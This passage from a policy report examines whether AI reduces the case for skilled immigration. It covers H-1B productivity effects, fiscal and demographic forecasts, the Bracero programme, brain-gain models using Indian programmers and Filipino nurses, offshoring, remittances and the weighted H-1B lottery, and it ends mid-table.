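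This pattern suggests that H-1B workers made their colleagues more productive, because a new technology that raised both incomes and demand for H-1B workers should have benefited STEM workers most. Incomes also rose in industries that bought from exposed industries, but not clearly in those that supplied them. Insurance buys a lot from exposed industries, and its workers' incomes rose about 1.6% in the 2010s relative to those of child day care workers, whose industry buys less.

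However, the evidence is weaker for invention than for productivity. Abramitzky and colleagues found no direct effect on patents. Earlier research had found more patents in regions with many H-1B workers, but the additional patents came mainly from industries that employed hardly any of them. The new result covers only publicly traded companies, and many software improvements are never patented. It is also weak evidence about university researchers, whom the cap exempts.

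The income estimates depend on how well the synthetic controls work. In yearly data from a period with no change to test, the method removed more than half of the bias when the researchers could match six or more earlier years, but only 12% when they could match two. The main results use census data with three earlier points (1980, 1990 and 2000). Varying the matching period changed the estimates little, but the researchers could not fully rule out other shocks to the same industries.

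These findings are evidence against the idea that skilled migrants only fill vacancies. Karp could still be right, however, because the gains seem to have come from doing specialized tasks well rather than from inventions. If AI can write the software that made insurers more productive, insurers may get the same benefit without the migrant. But if each programmer now directs several AI agents, one more good programmer may help colleagues and customers more than in 2005. The data end in 2019, so they cannot show which effect is larger.

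Skilled migrants also pay taxes, and replacing them with AI could reduce revenue even if output stayed the same. Suppose a government takes 30% of wages and 20% of profits. A developer who earns $100,000 pays $30,000 in tax. If her employer replaces her with AI that costs $20,000, the employer's profit rises by $80,000 and its tax bill by $16,000. Revenue falls by $14,000 unless the AI supplier's taxes or faster growth make up the difference. This is a reason to admit developers only while employers want them, since an unemployed migrant pays little tax.

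A large AI boom could still improve public finances more than any visa policy. *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US*, a Brookings working paper, estimates that by 2036 such a boom could cut the US deficit by about 5% of GDP. But more than half of that gain could disappear, partly because displaced workers may need support and because income may move from labour to capital, which could lower average tax rates. Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026) reports that a productivity surge with full employment would leave US debt at about 100% of GDP in 2035. If people left the labour force and each received $5,500 a year in federal aid, debt would reach about 108%.

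### A smaller workforce and an older population

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which makes nonpartisan forecasts for the US Congress, expects US deaths to exceed births from 2030, after which the population would shrink without immigration. Even with immigration, CBO's *The Demographic Outlook* (2026) projects that the number of people aged 25 to 64 for each person aged 65 or older will fall from 2.7 in 2026 to 2.2 in 2056.

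Skilled visas are too few to change this ratio much. Ten years of newcomers under the H-1B cap would add 850,000 people, about 0.5% of a US labour force of roughly 170 million, and some of them would leave. Ageing is therefore a much better argument for immigration in general than for the H-1B. Skilled migrants can still have a disproportionate effect if they pay high taxes or work in short-staffed hospitals.

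In its February outlook, CBO (2026) expects AI to partly make up for a smaller workforce, describing faster productivity growth from AI and slow growth of the labour supply as offsetting forces. *Trump's immigration curbs will help take 2.4 million people out of the workforce* (Bove, 2026) reports that CBO now expects 2.4 million fewer working-age people by 2035 than it forecast a year earlier, partly because of immigration policy. CBO also expects AI to make the economy 1% larger by 2036 than it would otherwise be.

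In CBO's forecast, AI adds roughly as much output as one year's downward revision to the population removes. If 70% of the missing 2.4 million people had worked, the labour force would have 1.7 million more workers, an increase of about 1%. AI does not reverse the effects of ageing. CBO still projects that the share of adults who work or look for work will fall from 62.5% in 2025 to 61.9% in 2036.

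Both sides of this comparison could be far off. CBO estimated that 410,000 more people entered the United States than left in 2025, but *Macroeconomic Implications of Immigration Flows, 2025–2028* (Brookings and AEI, 2026) estimates that more people left than entered. It projects that between 340,000 and 890,000 more people will leave than enter in 2026. At the midpoint of that range, the US population would shrink in 2026, four years before CBO expected it to start shrinking even with no immigration.

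CBO may also have underestimated AI. It finished its economic forecast in early December 2025, before much of the progress in AI agents, and assumed AI would add only 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Elmendorf, a former CBO director, told Columbia Gorge News that he would assume more, though he doubted anybody could know the real number. If AI added 0.5 points a year, output would be about 5% higher after ten years, enough to make up for several million missing workers. It would not make up for the 15.7 million, about 9% of the labour force, that the National Foundation for American Policy gave as an upper estimate for 2035.

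Total output is also a poor guide to whether there will be enough workers for hands-on jobs. CBO projects that the population aged 65 or older will grow by 1.6% a year until 2036, while the population aged 25 to 54 grows by 0.5%. Keeping the same number of carers for each older person would therefore require about 17% more carers by 2036, when the population aged 25 to 54 would be only about 5% larger. AI can reduce a care home's paperwork, but it cannot yet do physical care work such as lifting residents out of bed.

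Population ageing keeps demand high for nurses, therapists and care workers even if AI replaces programmers. Nurses and therapists can often get skilled visas, but most care workers do not meet the degree requirements. Displaced office workers could take some of these jobs, as Karp suggests. Whether they would depends largely on pay, which governments partly control because they fund much of the care.

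### What employers did when they lost migrant workers

The end of the US Bracero programme is a well-studied case of machines replacing migrants. At its height, the programme supplied US farms with almost half a million seasonal workers a year under agreements with Mexico. The Johnson administration ended it on 31 December 1964, hoping to raise the pay and employment of American farm workers.

In *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*, Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2017) used archives to work out how many braceros each state had employed. They then compared farm wages and employment before and after 1964 in states that lost about a third of their hired seasonal labour and states that had employed no braceros. Wages and employment followed similar paths in both groups, so they found no measurable benefit for American workers, although they cannot rule out a small one. Illegal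 migration does not explain the result, since Border Patrol arrests of Mexicans barely rose over the next few years.

Farmers replaced the braceros with machines where they could. Tomato harvesters, which roughly doubled each worker's output, had been on sale since the late 1950s, but few growers had bought them. Californian growers adopted them rapidly as soon as the braceros left, while growers in Ohio, who had barely relied on braceros, did not. No comparable machine existed for asparagus, strawberries, lettuce, celery or cucumbers, and the states that had employed braceros grew much less of these crops for years afterwards.

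The case supports Karp's claim that technology can replace migrants, but not his expectation that citizens will benefit. Farms mechanized some of the jobs and eliminated others when they stopped growing the crops. A ban on skilled visas might similarly lead firms to use AI for routine programming and abandon projects that AI could not do alone, without hiring more citizens.

Danish data show the same substitution in reverse, with immigration slowing automation. According to IZA's *Immigration or automation?* (2022), Mann and Pozzoli studied firms from 1995 to 2019 and found that a one percentage point increase in a municipality's share of non-Western migrants reduced the probability that a firm adopted robots by 7%. Because migrants might have moved to places with particular kinds of industry, the researchers predicted each municipality's migrant share from where people of each nationality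 had lived in 1993, before robots were common.

### Why offices may differ from farms and factories

Visa rules probably affect the use of AI less than the end of the Bracero programme affected the use of tomato harvesters. Growers knew about the harvesters but had little reason to buy them while they could hire braceros. For many office tasks, AI already costs a small fraction of a professional's pay, so firms have a reason to adopt it whether or not they can hire from abroad.

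Office work can also move abroad more easily. Glennon's research on H-1B employers suggests that a visa restriction may send a programming job to Toronto instead of to AI or an American. Skilled migrants can also help firms adopt technology, since some of them build AI systems. The Danish migrants supplied low-skilled labour that robots could replace, and the Danish research offers no evidence that they helped firms install the robots.

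AI is also more threatening to workers than earlier machines because it can do many kinds of work. A tomato harvester could not pick lettuce, so a farm worker could move to a different crop. AI can write code, draft contracts and analyse accounts, which leaves a displaced office worker with fewer similar jobs to move to. The studies of farms and robots may therefore underestimate how hard it will be for citizens to find other work.

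### Whether migrants take jobs that citizens need

Economists often answer claims like Karp's by pointing to the lump-of-labour fallacy, the mistaken belief that an economy has a fixed amount of work. If AI makes a service cheaper, customers can buy more of it or spend the savings on something else, and both can create jobs. *The Labor Supply Curve is Upward Sloping* (Galaasen, Kostøl and colleagues, 2025) points out that migrants also add to demand, because they consume as well as work.

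In a hypothetical economy with 1,000 jobs, citizens hold 900 and migrants hold 100. AI automates 200 of these jobs, and citizens and migrants lose them in proportion to their numbers, so 180 citizens become unemployed. The government then sends all the migrants home, and citizens can do any of the jobs they leave.

| Assumption | Jobs before migrants leave | Jobs after they leave | Unemployed citizens before | Unemployed citizens after |
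|---|---|---|---|---|
| The amount of work is fixed | 800 | 800 | 180 | 100 |
| Migrants' spending supports 60 jobs | 800 | 740 | 180 | 160 |
| AI also leads to 200 new jobs | 1,000 | 940 | 0 | 0, with 40 jobs unfilled |

If the amount of work is fixed, sending the migrants away gives jobs to 80 citizens. The number falls to 20 after counting the jobs that depended on the migrants' spending. If lower prices create as many jobs as AI removes, sending the migrants away gives no citizens jobs and leaves 40 posts that employers cannot fill.

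The example assumes that citizens can do the migrants' jobs, but often they can't. The young Americans with the clearest losses in AI-exposed work had no degree, and few of them could replace a foreign engineer at short notice. Junior American programmers compete much more directly with foreign graduates. Abramitzky and colleagues found a small loss among native-born STEM graduates, which suggests that this competition is real, although other citizens gained more.

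New jobs may also come too late or pay too little for the people who lost the old ones. Bennett and Johnsen (2025), in *Intersecting Shocks*, provide the best evidence for this. They followed Norwegian men from 2000 to 2015, while factories adopted robots and the EU's 2004 enlargement brought many workers from central and eastern Europe. Within construction, they compared occupations that required a Norwegian licence, where few migrants could work, with occupations that did not. By 2017, migrants from the new member states held 7% of the jobs in licensed construction industries and 22% in unlicensed ones.

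In Norway, workers exposed to both robots and immigration lost 2.5 percentage points more of their earnings than workers exposed only to robots. Most kept working, but more of them moved into lower-paid service jobs or to employers that paid less. Robots had reduced the number of factory jobs that builders could move to, while migrants increased competition in construction. Something similar could happen to graduates if AI took over junior analysts' work just as more migrants entered the project management jobs those analysts might have moved into. But the Norwegian losses were among men without a college education, and most of the new migrants had no degree either.

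The lump-of-labour objection also depends on people having an advantage in at least some of the new work. It fails if AI can do new tasks as cheaply as old ones and firms can run as much AI as they want at the same price. More demand would then mean more computing, not more jobs. AI's price would also limit pay:

highest pay per day = AI's cost per task × tasks a person completes in a day

If AI can write a market report for $20 and an analyst can write two equally good ones a day, employers would pay the analyst at most $40 a day for that work. Limited computing power could protect workers for a time, because firms would reserve AI for the most valuable tasks and leave the rest to humans. Customers may also prefer a human teacher or therapist even when AI is cheaper.

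Ending skilled immigration would still do little for citizens' pay in such an economy. If fewer migrants applied for analysts' jobs, firms would use more AI at $20 a report instead of raising wages. Citizens could benefit from less competition with migrants for jobs that AI cannot do, such as plumbing, if demand for that work did not grow. But the H-1B seldom covers such jobs, so ending it would leave most of that competition unchanged.

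AI has not yet removed the need for skilled immigration in the United States, as total employment in the occupations most exposed to AI has grown since late 2022. The weaker hiring of young people could be an early sign that it will, but it could also mean that firms want experienced workers to direct AI.

### The best replies on each side

Supporters of Karp's view can argue that people who settle may work for decades, far longer than anyone can forecast AI's development. Earlier studies of immigration cover a time when people could always do some new tasks better than machines, so they cannot show what would happen if that changed. A government can reopen a visa route within a year or two, but it cannot easily or fairly remove families that have settled. On this view, admitting fewer people now is a sensible precaution even if AI never replaces most professionals.

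Another argument for limiting immigration does not assume a fixed number of jobs. If AI eventually produces most income and governments tax it to support everyone, each additional resident will receive a share whether or not they work. Existing citizens might then gain from a smaller population, as the residents of an oil-rich state can today. That would be a reason to limit permanent residence, but no country has reached the level of automation and redistribution it requires.

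Defenders of skilled immigration can reply that a general ban on sponsored visas would mostly stop firms from hiring for work that AI still does poorly. Waiting also has drawbacks. The income gains in industries that bought from H-1B employers were larger in the 2010s than in the decade before, so a country that stopped admitting engineers in 2026 might not see the full loss until the 2040s. By then, foreign students and the firms that wanted to hire them might have gone elsewhere.

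For employer-sponsored visas, the defenders currently have the better argument, because an employer's willingness to pay for a migrant is more direct evidence of demand than a forecast about AI. The precautionary argument is stronger for points-tested visas that give permanent residence to early-career workers in highly exposed occupations, since they can arrive without a job offer and may need work for another thirty years.

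## Brain drain and brain gain in sending countries

When rich countries admit fewer skilled migrants, poorer countries keep graduates who would otherwise have left. This doesn't necessarily make the poorer countries better off. The chance of a job abroad is one reason people in India study programming and people in the Philippines study nursing. If AI or stricter visa rules remove that chance, fewer people may study these subjects.

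Emigration is a brain drain if it reduces the number of educated people in a country, and a brain gain if it increases that number. Abarcar and Theoharides (2021), in *Medical Worker Migration and Origin-Country Human Capital*, trace the theory of brain drain to Bhagwati and Hamada in 1974. Mountford and, separately, Stark and colleagues proposed the theory of brain gain in 1997, and Beine, Docquier and Rapoport developed it in 2001.

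### How emigration can leave a country with more graduates

In the standard model of brain gain, young people decide whether to train before they know whether they will be able to emigrate. Training raises their lifetime earnings by one amount if they stay (the home premium) and by a larger amount if they leave (the premium abroad). If p is the chance that a trained person emigrates, people train when:

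(1 − p) × home premium + p × premium abroad > cost of training

The cost varies because some people learn more easily or have richer parents. If a share F of the population trains and only trained people can emigrate, the educated share of those who remain is:

educated share = F × (1 − p) ÷ (1 − p × F)

Emigration removes some graduates, which lowers this share, but it also gives more people a reason to train, which raises F.

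The numbers in this example are invented. The home premium is 2, the premium abroad is 10, and the cost of training is spread evenly from 0 to 10 across the population. If nobody can emigrate, everyone with a cost below 2 trains, which is 20% of people. If trained people have a 10% chance of emigrating, the expected premium rises to (0.9 × 2) + (0.1 × 10) = 2.8, so 28% train. A tenth of them leave, and the trained share of the remaining population is 0.28 × 0.9 ÷ (1 − 0.028) = 25.9%.

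| Situation | Share who train | Educated share of those who remain |
|---|---|---|
| No emigration | 20% | 20.0% |
| 10% chance of emigrating | 28% | 25.9% |
| Chance falls to 5%: at first | 28% | 27.0% |
| Chance falls to 5%: later | 24% | 23.1% |
| Chance falls to 5% and AI cuts the home premium to 1.5: later | 19% | 18.5% |
| 10% chance, but training places fixed at 20% | 20% | 18.4% |

When the chance of emigrating falls to 5%, the number of educated people in the country rises at first because more of those who have already trained stay. A few years later, the educated share is lower than before because fewer young people have trained. A government could easily mistake the initial rise for a lasting benefit.

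If AI also makes skilled work less valuable at home, the educated share ends up below the 20% the country had without emigration. This drop comes from the lower home premium rather than from emigration, because at a premium of 1.5 only 15% would train even if nobody could emigrate.

The result reverses if universities cannot take more students. The chance of emigrating then only makes people compete harder for the same places, and every graduate who leaves is a loss. Such a country gains from fewer visas. Cutting the chance of emigrating from 10% to 5% would raise the educated share of its population from 18.4% to 19.2%.

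AI could also reduce what skilled migrants earn abroad. In this example, where the chance of emigrating is 10%, the premium abroad would have to fall from 10 to about 3.7 before emigration caused a brain drain. A large fall in foreign pay can therefore shrink the brain gain without eliminating it.

Very high emigration can cause a brain drain even when training expands freely. In the example, the number of educated people who stay peaks when 37.5% of graduates emigrate. If more than 75% emigrate, fewer stay than if nobody could emigrate.

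The model assumes that people correctly judge their chances of emigrating and that graduates who stay can use their skills. If students overestimate their chances, or study subjects that don't lead to work at home, the country may have more graduates without being better off.

### Indian programmers and the H-1B

Changes in the H-1B cap affected what people in India studied, according to *The IT Boom and Other Unintended Consequences of Chasing the American Dream* (Khanna and Morales, 2024). Congress raised the cap in the late 1990s and cut it in 2004, for reasons that had little to do with Indian students. But India's economy was also changing, so comparing enrolment before and after each change in the cap would not isolate the effect of the visas.

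Khanna and Morales compared courses by how many of their earlier graduates worked in the United States, which they counted using LinkedIn profiles. American employers are more likely to know a course with many such alumni, so its students should gain most from a higher visa cap. The data cover 437 colleges and ten fields of study from 2000 to 2010.

In the strictest version of the analysis, a 10% higher cap raised enrolment by about 1.2% more in a course whose links were one standard deviation stronger. At that rate, a two-thirds cut in the cap, like the one in 2004, would reduce enrolment in the better-connected course by about 12% relative to the less connected one. The number of students who passed their exams changed by almost the same percentage, so the extra students were not just weak candidates who failed.

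When the number of migrants to the United States from an Indian region and occupation rose by 1%, local employment in that occupation also rose, by 0.56%, mainly among young people. Around 2000, India had about two IT workers for every Indian working in IT in the United States. If the 0.56% applied to all of India's IT workers, 100 extra migrants would mean about 112 extra IT workers in India. Some of these workers would otherwise have had other skilled jobs, so India's total number of educated people would rise by less.

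Khanna and Morales built a model of the US and Indian economies to estimate what would have happened if half as many Indians had migrated on H-1B visas between 1995 and 2010. Compared with that scenario, they found that actual migration raised 2010 IT output by 25% in India and 1% in the US. Many Indians who had learned to program in the hope of leaving stayed and worked for Indian firms, and others returned with experience when their visas ran out. Competition left US-born computer scientists worse off, although the average worker in each country gained.

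Khanna and Morales conclude that India gained from migration, but their model shows a loss if people can't change occupation. They have some support for assuming that people can, because the model predicts a 0.59% rise in local employment for each 1% increase in migrants, close to the 0.56% they measured.

Pay abroad, as well as the number of visas, affects the skilled workforce in sending countries. In *Brain drain or brain gain?*, a review in *Science*, Batista, Han and colleagues (2025) report that when migration raised the earnings of Indians in the United States by 10%, IT employment in India rose by 5.8%. If the effect is the same in reverse, AI could shrink India's IT workforce by lowering programmers' pay in America, even if no Indian firm used it.

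Indian students now have more reasons to study computing than in the 1990s. After the H-1B visa cap fell in 2004, engineering enrolment dropped only temporarily in the states with the strongest American links, because the IT boom had reached India. Losing the H-1B route alone would therefore probably do less damage now than in 1999. AI is a greater threat if it reduces demand for programmers in India and the United States at once, because students would then also lose the domestic jobs that kept enrolment up after 2004.

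### Filipino nurses

US policy towards Filipino nurses is a good test of brain gain because the United States suddenly admitted many more of them, then far fewer. In 2000, Congress released unused green cards and relaxed the limits on each country. The supply of green cards ran out without warning in February 2007. The number of Filipino nurses moving to the United States rose from fewer than 2,000 in 2000 to about 7,000 in 2006, then fell back to about 2,000.

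Abarcar and Theoharides compared Philippine provinces that had sent many nurses to the United States in 1990 with those that had sent few. Nurses often follow relatives and neighbours, so the extra visas mattered more in the provinces that had sent many. Nursing enrolment in those provinces rose relative to the others after 2000 and fell back after 2007. Any cause other than the visas would have had to appear and disappear in the same provinces at the same times.

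For each additional nurse who left, 21 more students graduated in nursing but about nine more nurses got a licence, partly because the additional graduates were less likely to pass the exam. Most of the additional students had switched from other subjects, but they were more likely to finish their degrees, so the total number of college graduates rose.

Even a small chance of emigrating could attract nine new nurses for each one who left, because nurses in the United States earned about 13 times as much as college-educated workers in the Philippines and could bring their families. Colleges also responded quickly. About 85% of nursing programmes were private, and most of the new ones opened at colleges that already taught other subjects.

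Nursing education in the Philippines took years to adjust. Enrolment rose from 90,000 in 2000 to more than 400,000 in 2006. Because the degree takes four years, the number of graduates did not peak until 2009, two years after the United States had stopped issuing the extra visas. That year 113,484 students graduated, more than 50 for every Filipino nurse moving to the United States.

Batista and colleagues note that some people who trained as nurses ended up in Philippine call centres or as domestic workers abroad. It is unclear whether nursing school left them worse off, because no study has established what they would have done without it. Computing students face a similar risk, since those who began a four-year degree in mid-2022 and graduated in 2026 chose it before ChatGPT came out.

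In a World Bank blog post, Theoharides and Abarcar warned that their findings might not apply to the least developed countries, where colleges may be unable to expand. These countries more closely fit the model with fixed training places, in which emigration lowers the educated share of the population.

### When brain gain is likely

Batista and colleagues conclude that opportunities to migrate often increase the number of skilled people in the countries migrants leave. This is most likely when jobs abroad pay much more, migration is uncertain, colleges can expand, and graduates who stay can find work that uses their skills. The best evidence comes from a few large middle-income countries, including India, the Philippines and Mexico. There is much less evidence on small or very poor countries, even though these often lose a larger share of their graduates. About 18% of people from low-income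 countries who have a bachelor's degree live in OECD countries.

Research in Europe has found losses from emigration. In Italy, a one-standard-deviation rise in the emigration of young, skilled people after a recession reduced the creation of new firms by 4.8%. When workers from the EU's new eastern members gained access to western European jobs, labour costs at home rose by 7% and productivity fell by 6%, although these effects faded as firms adjusted.

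Migrants can also help their home countries from abroad by investing, putting firms in touch with customers and sharing technical knowledge. One study used a 1990 US immigration reform that admitted more scientists and engineers from some countries than from others. It found that a 10% larger network of migrants raised manufacturing output in their home country by 3%. These networks take decades to build, so a fall in new visas would weaken them slowly.

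Job losses abroad could help some home countries at first. Indian IT workers who returned when their H-1B visas expired helped move software production to India. A developer who loses an American job to AI and returns to Bengaluru may bring similar experience. But she will be less useful to Indian firms than the earlier returnees were if AI can do the same work there.

### When the work moves instead of the worker

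A visa refusal in the United States can create a job in India. In *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?*, Glennon (2020) matched visa records with government surveys of US multinationals and their foreign offices. She compared firms that had relied heavily on H-1B workers with firms that had not, before and after the cap fell in 2004. Employment grew by 27% more in the foreign offices of the heavily reliant firms, according to NBER's *Restricting Visas for Skilled Workers Leads to Offshoring* (2020).

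Firms that relied on H-1B workers might have been expanding abroad anyway, so Glennon also used the 2007 and 2008 visa lotteries, which randomly determined how many of the workers a firm wanted it could hire. Firms with larger shortfalls hired more people abroad. For every rejected visa, multinationals added 0.4 foreign employees on average, and the most globalised ones added 0.9. Most of the growth was in India, China and Canada, and research and development jobs were the most affected.

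At the average multinational, 100 visa rejections would lead to about 40 jobs abroad. The firm may fill some of the other 60 posts with Americans or cancel the work. Companies without foreign offices cannot move jobs abroad as easily, so the average for all employers is probably lower.

Restricting visas could also reduce offshoring to some countries. Glennon points to research showing that migrants help their employers set up offices in their home countries. Olney and Pozzoli found that immigration from a country increased offshoring to that country but reduced offshoring elsewhere. If fewer Indian engineers worked in Seattle, employers there might therefore add jobs in Vancouver but have fewer staff who know how to open an office in Hyderabad.

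Many foreign offices in India are "global capability centres", where a multinational's own staff write its software, keep accounts or analyse data. Indian IT services companies such as Tata Consultancy Services (TCS) and Infosys do similar work for clients. If an American bank moves a project from TCS to its own centre in Bengaluru, TCS needs fewer people but the work stays in India. Hiring by IT services companies therefore only partly measures demand for Indian programmers.

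Glennon studied firms that still wanted the workers they couldn't bring in. AI may eliminate the work, leaving no job to move abroad. At Glennon's average rate, a firm that wanted ten foreign programmers and got no visas would hire four people abroad. If AI cut the number of programmers it wanted from ten to five, it would hire only two.

### Whether AI replaces offshore work or makes it easier to send abroad

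AI can also reduce the cost of working at a distance, for example by translating messages or summarising a customer's history. A firm that cares only about cost will send work abroad if:

pay abroad + cost of distance < pay at home

Suppose a support worker costs $30 an hour in Ohio and $10 in Manila, but misunderstandings and extra supervision add $22 an hour in Manila. The Manila total is $32, so the job stays in Ohio. If AI reduces these extra costs to $12, the total falls to $22 and the job moves. If AI can later do the whole job for $6 an hour, neither worker is needed. AI could therefore increase offshore employment and then reduce it, so growth in offshore jobs today does not show that they will last.

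India's five largest IT services companies added 16,055 employees between April and September 2026, according to Business Standard's *IT companies add 16,055 employees in H1FY27, but demand remains weak* (2026). They added 3,097 in the same months of 2025, mainly because TCS was laying off nearly 20,000 people. Gaurav Vasu of the research firm UnearthInsight expected the five companies' workforce to grow by 3–4% over the year, roughly in line with the industry's revenue growth of 2–4%, and did not regard the first-half increase as a recovery.

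Revenue and staff can grow at similar rates even if AI has reduced the labour these companies need, so their revenue doesn't measure how much work AI has replaced. If AI lets each programmer do more and clients demand lower prices in return, revenue per worker can stay the same. Business Standard's *India's IT companies likely to see sombre H1 FY27 as weakness persists* (2026) lists pressure from AI on prices and productivity among the causes of weak demand, along with economic uncertainty and geopolitical instability.

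Neeti Sharma, head of the staffing firm TeamLease Digital, told Business Standard that companies were laying off more people than they replaced among staff with five to twelve years' experience in software maintenance, manual testing and technical support. She attributed this to AI doing more of the routine work. Hiring for AI, cloud computing, cybersecurity and specialised engineering was growing by about 16% a year, while IT hiring as a whole had fallen by 3%. Sharma cautioned that people who lost routine jobs might not have the skills for the new ones.

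This differs from the United States and Canada, where losses were clearest among beginners. TCS expects to hire 25,000 new graduates this financial year, and Infosys 20,000. New graduates are cheap to employ in India, so firms may prefer to cut more expensive mid-career staff. But the graduates mostly replace people who leave. TCS had 598,056 employees in September and an annual attrition rate of 13.3% (Dhruvaraj, 2026, *TCS adds 4,458 employees in Q2, on boards 10,000 freshers*). At that rate, about 80,000 people leave TCS each year, more than three times the number of graduates it plans to hire.

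AI also brings Indian IT companies new business. Business Standard's *BFSI demand, AI revenue help Indian IT firms weather Q2 growth slowdown* (2026) reports that AI revenue and demand from banks and insurers helped them through a weak quarter. *Mass Hiring in the IT Sector a Thing of Past* (Sangeetha G, 2026) reports that the ratings agency Crisil still expects their revenue and staff to grow slowly in this financial year and the next.

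Stricter US visa rules have sent some work to India. As Indian IT companies applied for fewer H-1B visas, they kept more of their existing visa holders, hired locally in America and moved more work offshore, according to Business Standard's *H-1B costs soar, prompting Indian IT companies to rethink US hiring* (2026). Visa policy may therefore have caused part of India's recent growth, which could hide a fall in demand due to AI.

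The Philippines depends more on customer service, which chatbots can often handle. Yet its outsourcing industry employed about 1.9 million people in 2025, earned $40 billion and was still growing in 2026 (The Straits Times, *AI was supposed to kill this industry*, 2026). Contact centres and related services employed 1.68 million people by June 2026 (Quiambao, *PH contact center sector grows to 1.68 million workers despite AI expansion*, 2026), up 4% (Ayeng, *AI remains helpful to contact centers*, 2026). Both contact-centre figures come from an industry association, which has an interest in presenting AI as good for the sector.

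There are also signs of strain. *The Philippine Paradox* (Ammachchi, 2026) reports that export revenue from services is still rising but employment is growing more slowly. AI could explain this by letting each worker handle more calls, but a move into better-paid services could too. The industry has shifted its strategy from adding staff to AI skills and more valuable work, according to Newsbytes.PH's *IT-BPM roadmap puts AI skills, higher-value services at center of 2028 push* (2026). The Straits Times identifies entry-level jobs as the main challenge.

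American data are consistent with some of this work moving abroad. Dominski and colleagues linked a fall in young workers' employment in the United States to AI, and customer service representatives accounted for about a quarter of that fall, while Philippine contact centres kept growing. However, nobody has shown that these jobs moved abroad or that AI made them easier to move. The evidence that AI is replacing routine offshore tasks is more direct, though it comes largely from a recruiter's account rather than a controlled study.

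US policy may also cause future job losses in call centres. The United States plans to curb offshore call centres, according to The Star's *US plans to curb the call centre industry* (2026). If it does so while chatbots improve, a fall in Philippine call-centre employment will be as hard to attribute to AI as the fall in H-1B registrations.

### Money sent home

Skilled migrants also support their home countries with remittances, the money they send to relatives. More educated migrants send more, according to data from 11 destination countries that Batista and colleagues cite. The total can be written as:

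remittances = migrants abroad × average earnings × share sent home

If AI reduced the number of skilled migrants by 20% and the earnings of the rest by 10%, remittances from skilled migrants would fall by 28% (1 − 0.8 × 0.9), assuming they still sent home the same share of their earnings.

A fall in new visas reduces remittances slowly, because most of the money comes from people who are already abroad. Suppose 100,000 migrants from one country work abroad, and each year 10,000 arrive and 10,000 return. If arrivals halve, 95,000 are abroad a year later, so remittances fall by about 5%. But if a tenth of the original 100,000 lose their jobs to AI, remittances could fall by 10% within months.

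Changes in migrants' earnings have lasting effects on the places they come from. One study in the Philippines used sudden exchange rate changes that raised the home value of some migrants' wages more than others'. Provinces whose migrants gained more went on to have higher incomes within the Philippines, as families invested in education and small businesses. Later migrants from these provinces were also better educated and more likely to do skilled work abroad.

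Migrants' losses can also spread to their home communities. Mexican communities whose migrants suffered most in the US recession after 2007 invested less in education in the short run. Job losses among programmers could have a similar effect in parts of India, although families of skilled migrants may have more savings. Most studies of remittances cover migrants of all skill levels, so they are only a rough guide to what would happen if H-1B workers lost their jobs.

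### Doctors and nurses

AI is less likely to reduce the emigration of health workers. Rich countries may keep recruiting nurses even if they sponsor far fewer programmers, because ageing populations still need people to care for them in person.

Batista and colleagues report that about a third of doctors trained in Ghana have emigrated and that 500 nurses a month were leaving the country in 2022. The World Health Organization lists 55 countries where recruiters should take extra precautions to avoid causing shortages.

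The number of health workers a country must train to make up for emigration rises quickly with the share who leave:

training needed = training without emigration ÷ (1 − share who leave)

If a third of a country's doctors emigrate, it must train 50% more to have as many at home as if none had left. Philippine nursing colleges expanded much more than that. But medical schools are harder to expand than programming courses, and a country with few teaching hospitals may not manage a 50% increase.

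Even so, researchers have not found that emigration usually causes large shortages. A study of 53 African countries found that higher emigration of doctors and nurses did not substantially reduce their number at home, and found no evidence that it increased infant deaths or disease. Batista and colleagues suggest that the distribution of staff within countries may matter more. Stopping emigration would not have sent doctors to rural Nigerian communities, but when the government randomly assigned new doctors to them, infant deaths fell enough to close the gap with the cities.

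These findings are reassuring about the average country but not necessarily about Ghana. An average across 53 countries can hide serious losses in a few of them, and recruitment may increase as rich countries age. Low staff numbers at home may also have causes other than emigration, such as too few paid hospital posts.

If AI reduces demand for programmers but not for nurses, students may switch to nursing from other subjects, as Filipinos have done before. India and the Philippines could then train more nurses to work abroad and in their own hospitals. If the number of training places is fixed, however, students would only compete harder for them, and the country would still lose nurses.

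AI could speed up this recruitment. Clemens, Dempster and Calderone, in *Leveraging AI to Expand Skilled Labour Mobility*, suggest using AI to translate and check foreign qualifications, a process that can otherwise take months. That would help nurses who want to leave, but it would also increase the loss for countries that cannot train replacements.

To prevent such losses, Clemens proposed Global Skill Partnerships in 2012. Under these agreements, the destination country helps train people in the country of origin, including some who will stay. This can pay for extra training places, so emigration need not leave the country of origin with fewer nurses. Calderone, Italy's labour minister, reports that Italy has approved 101 training projects in 29 countries since 2024, for about 10,000 workers in occupations with shortages. Italy also plans to offer nearly 500,000 places to workers from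 partner countries between 2026 and 2028, about 50 times the number of people the approved projects would train.

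## How selection rules could change

Most proposals for reforming skilled visas would give more weight to pay and less to officials' judgments about skill and labor shortages. Pay is easy to check, and it shows how much an employer values a worker now. But a visa can lead to decades of residence, and AI may change the value of the work within a few years. Governments could also revise their occupation lists more often, open separate routes for AI specialists, or let migrants change employers more easily, so that less depends on the initial visa decision.

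### The weighted H-1B lottery

Since February 2026, the United States has given better-paid workers more entries in the H-1B lottery. Under DHS's *Weighted Selection Process for Registrants and Petitioners* (2025), the employer compares the salary it offers with four official wage levels for that occupation in that area. The highest level the salary reaches determines the number of entries, from one at Level I to four at Level IV. A worker can be selected only once, however many entries they have.

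The Labor Department created the wage levels to check that employers pay H-1B workers the prevailing wage. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, explains that the levels approximate seniority within an occupation. An older report by the Economic Policy Institute (EPI) gives the share of local pay that each level corresponds to. DHS estimated the odds of selection from earlier years' registrations and petitions, according to Brown Immigration Law's *Final Rule Imposing Weighted Selection Process for H-1B Lottery*.

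| Level | Official label | Percentile of local pay | Entries | Estimated chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Entry | 17th | 1 | 15.29% |
| II | Qualified | 34th | 2 | 30.58% |
| III | Experienced | 50th | 3 | 45.87% |
| IV | Fully competent | 67th | 4 | 61.16% |

In the years DHS used for its estimates, everyone had about a 30% chance of selection. The actual odds in March 2026 were better at most levels because employers registered far fewer people. DHS also overstated the advantage of Level IV by assuming that four entries make a person exactly four times as likely to win. If each entry had a separate 15.29% chance, someone with four would win 1 − 0.8471⁴ = 49% of the time, because sometimes more than one of their entries would win, and the extra places would go to other people.

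Because the levels depend on occupation and area, a senior worker in a low-paid occupation can have better odds than a junior engineer who earns more. The wage levels in this example are invented:

| | Senior accountant, small city | Junior chip engineer, Silicon Valley |
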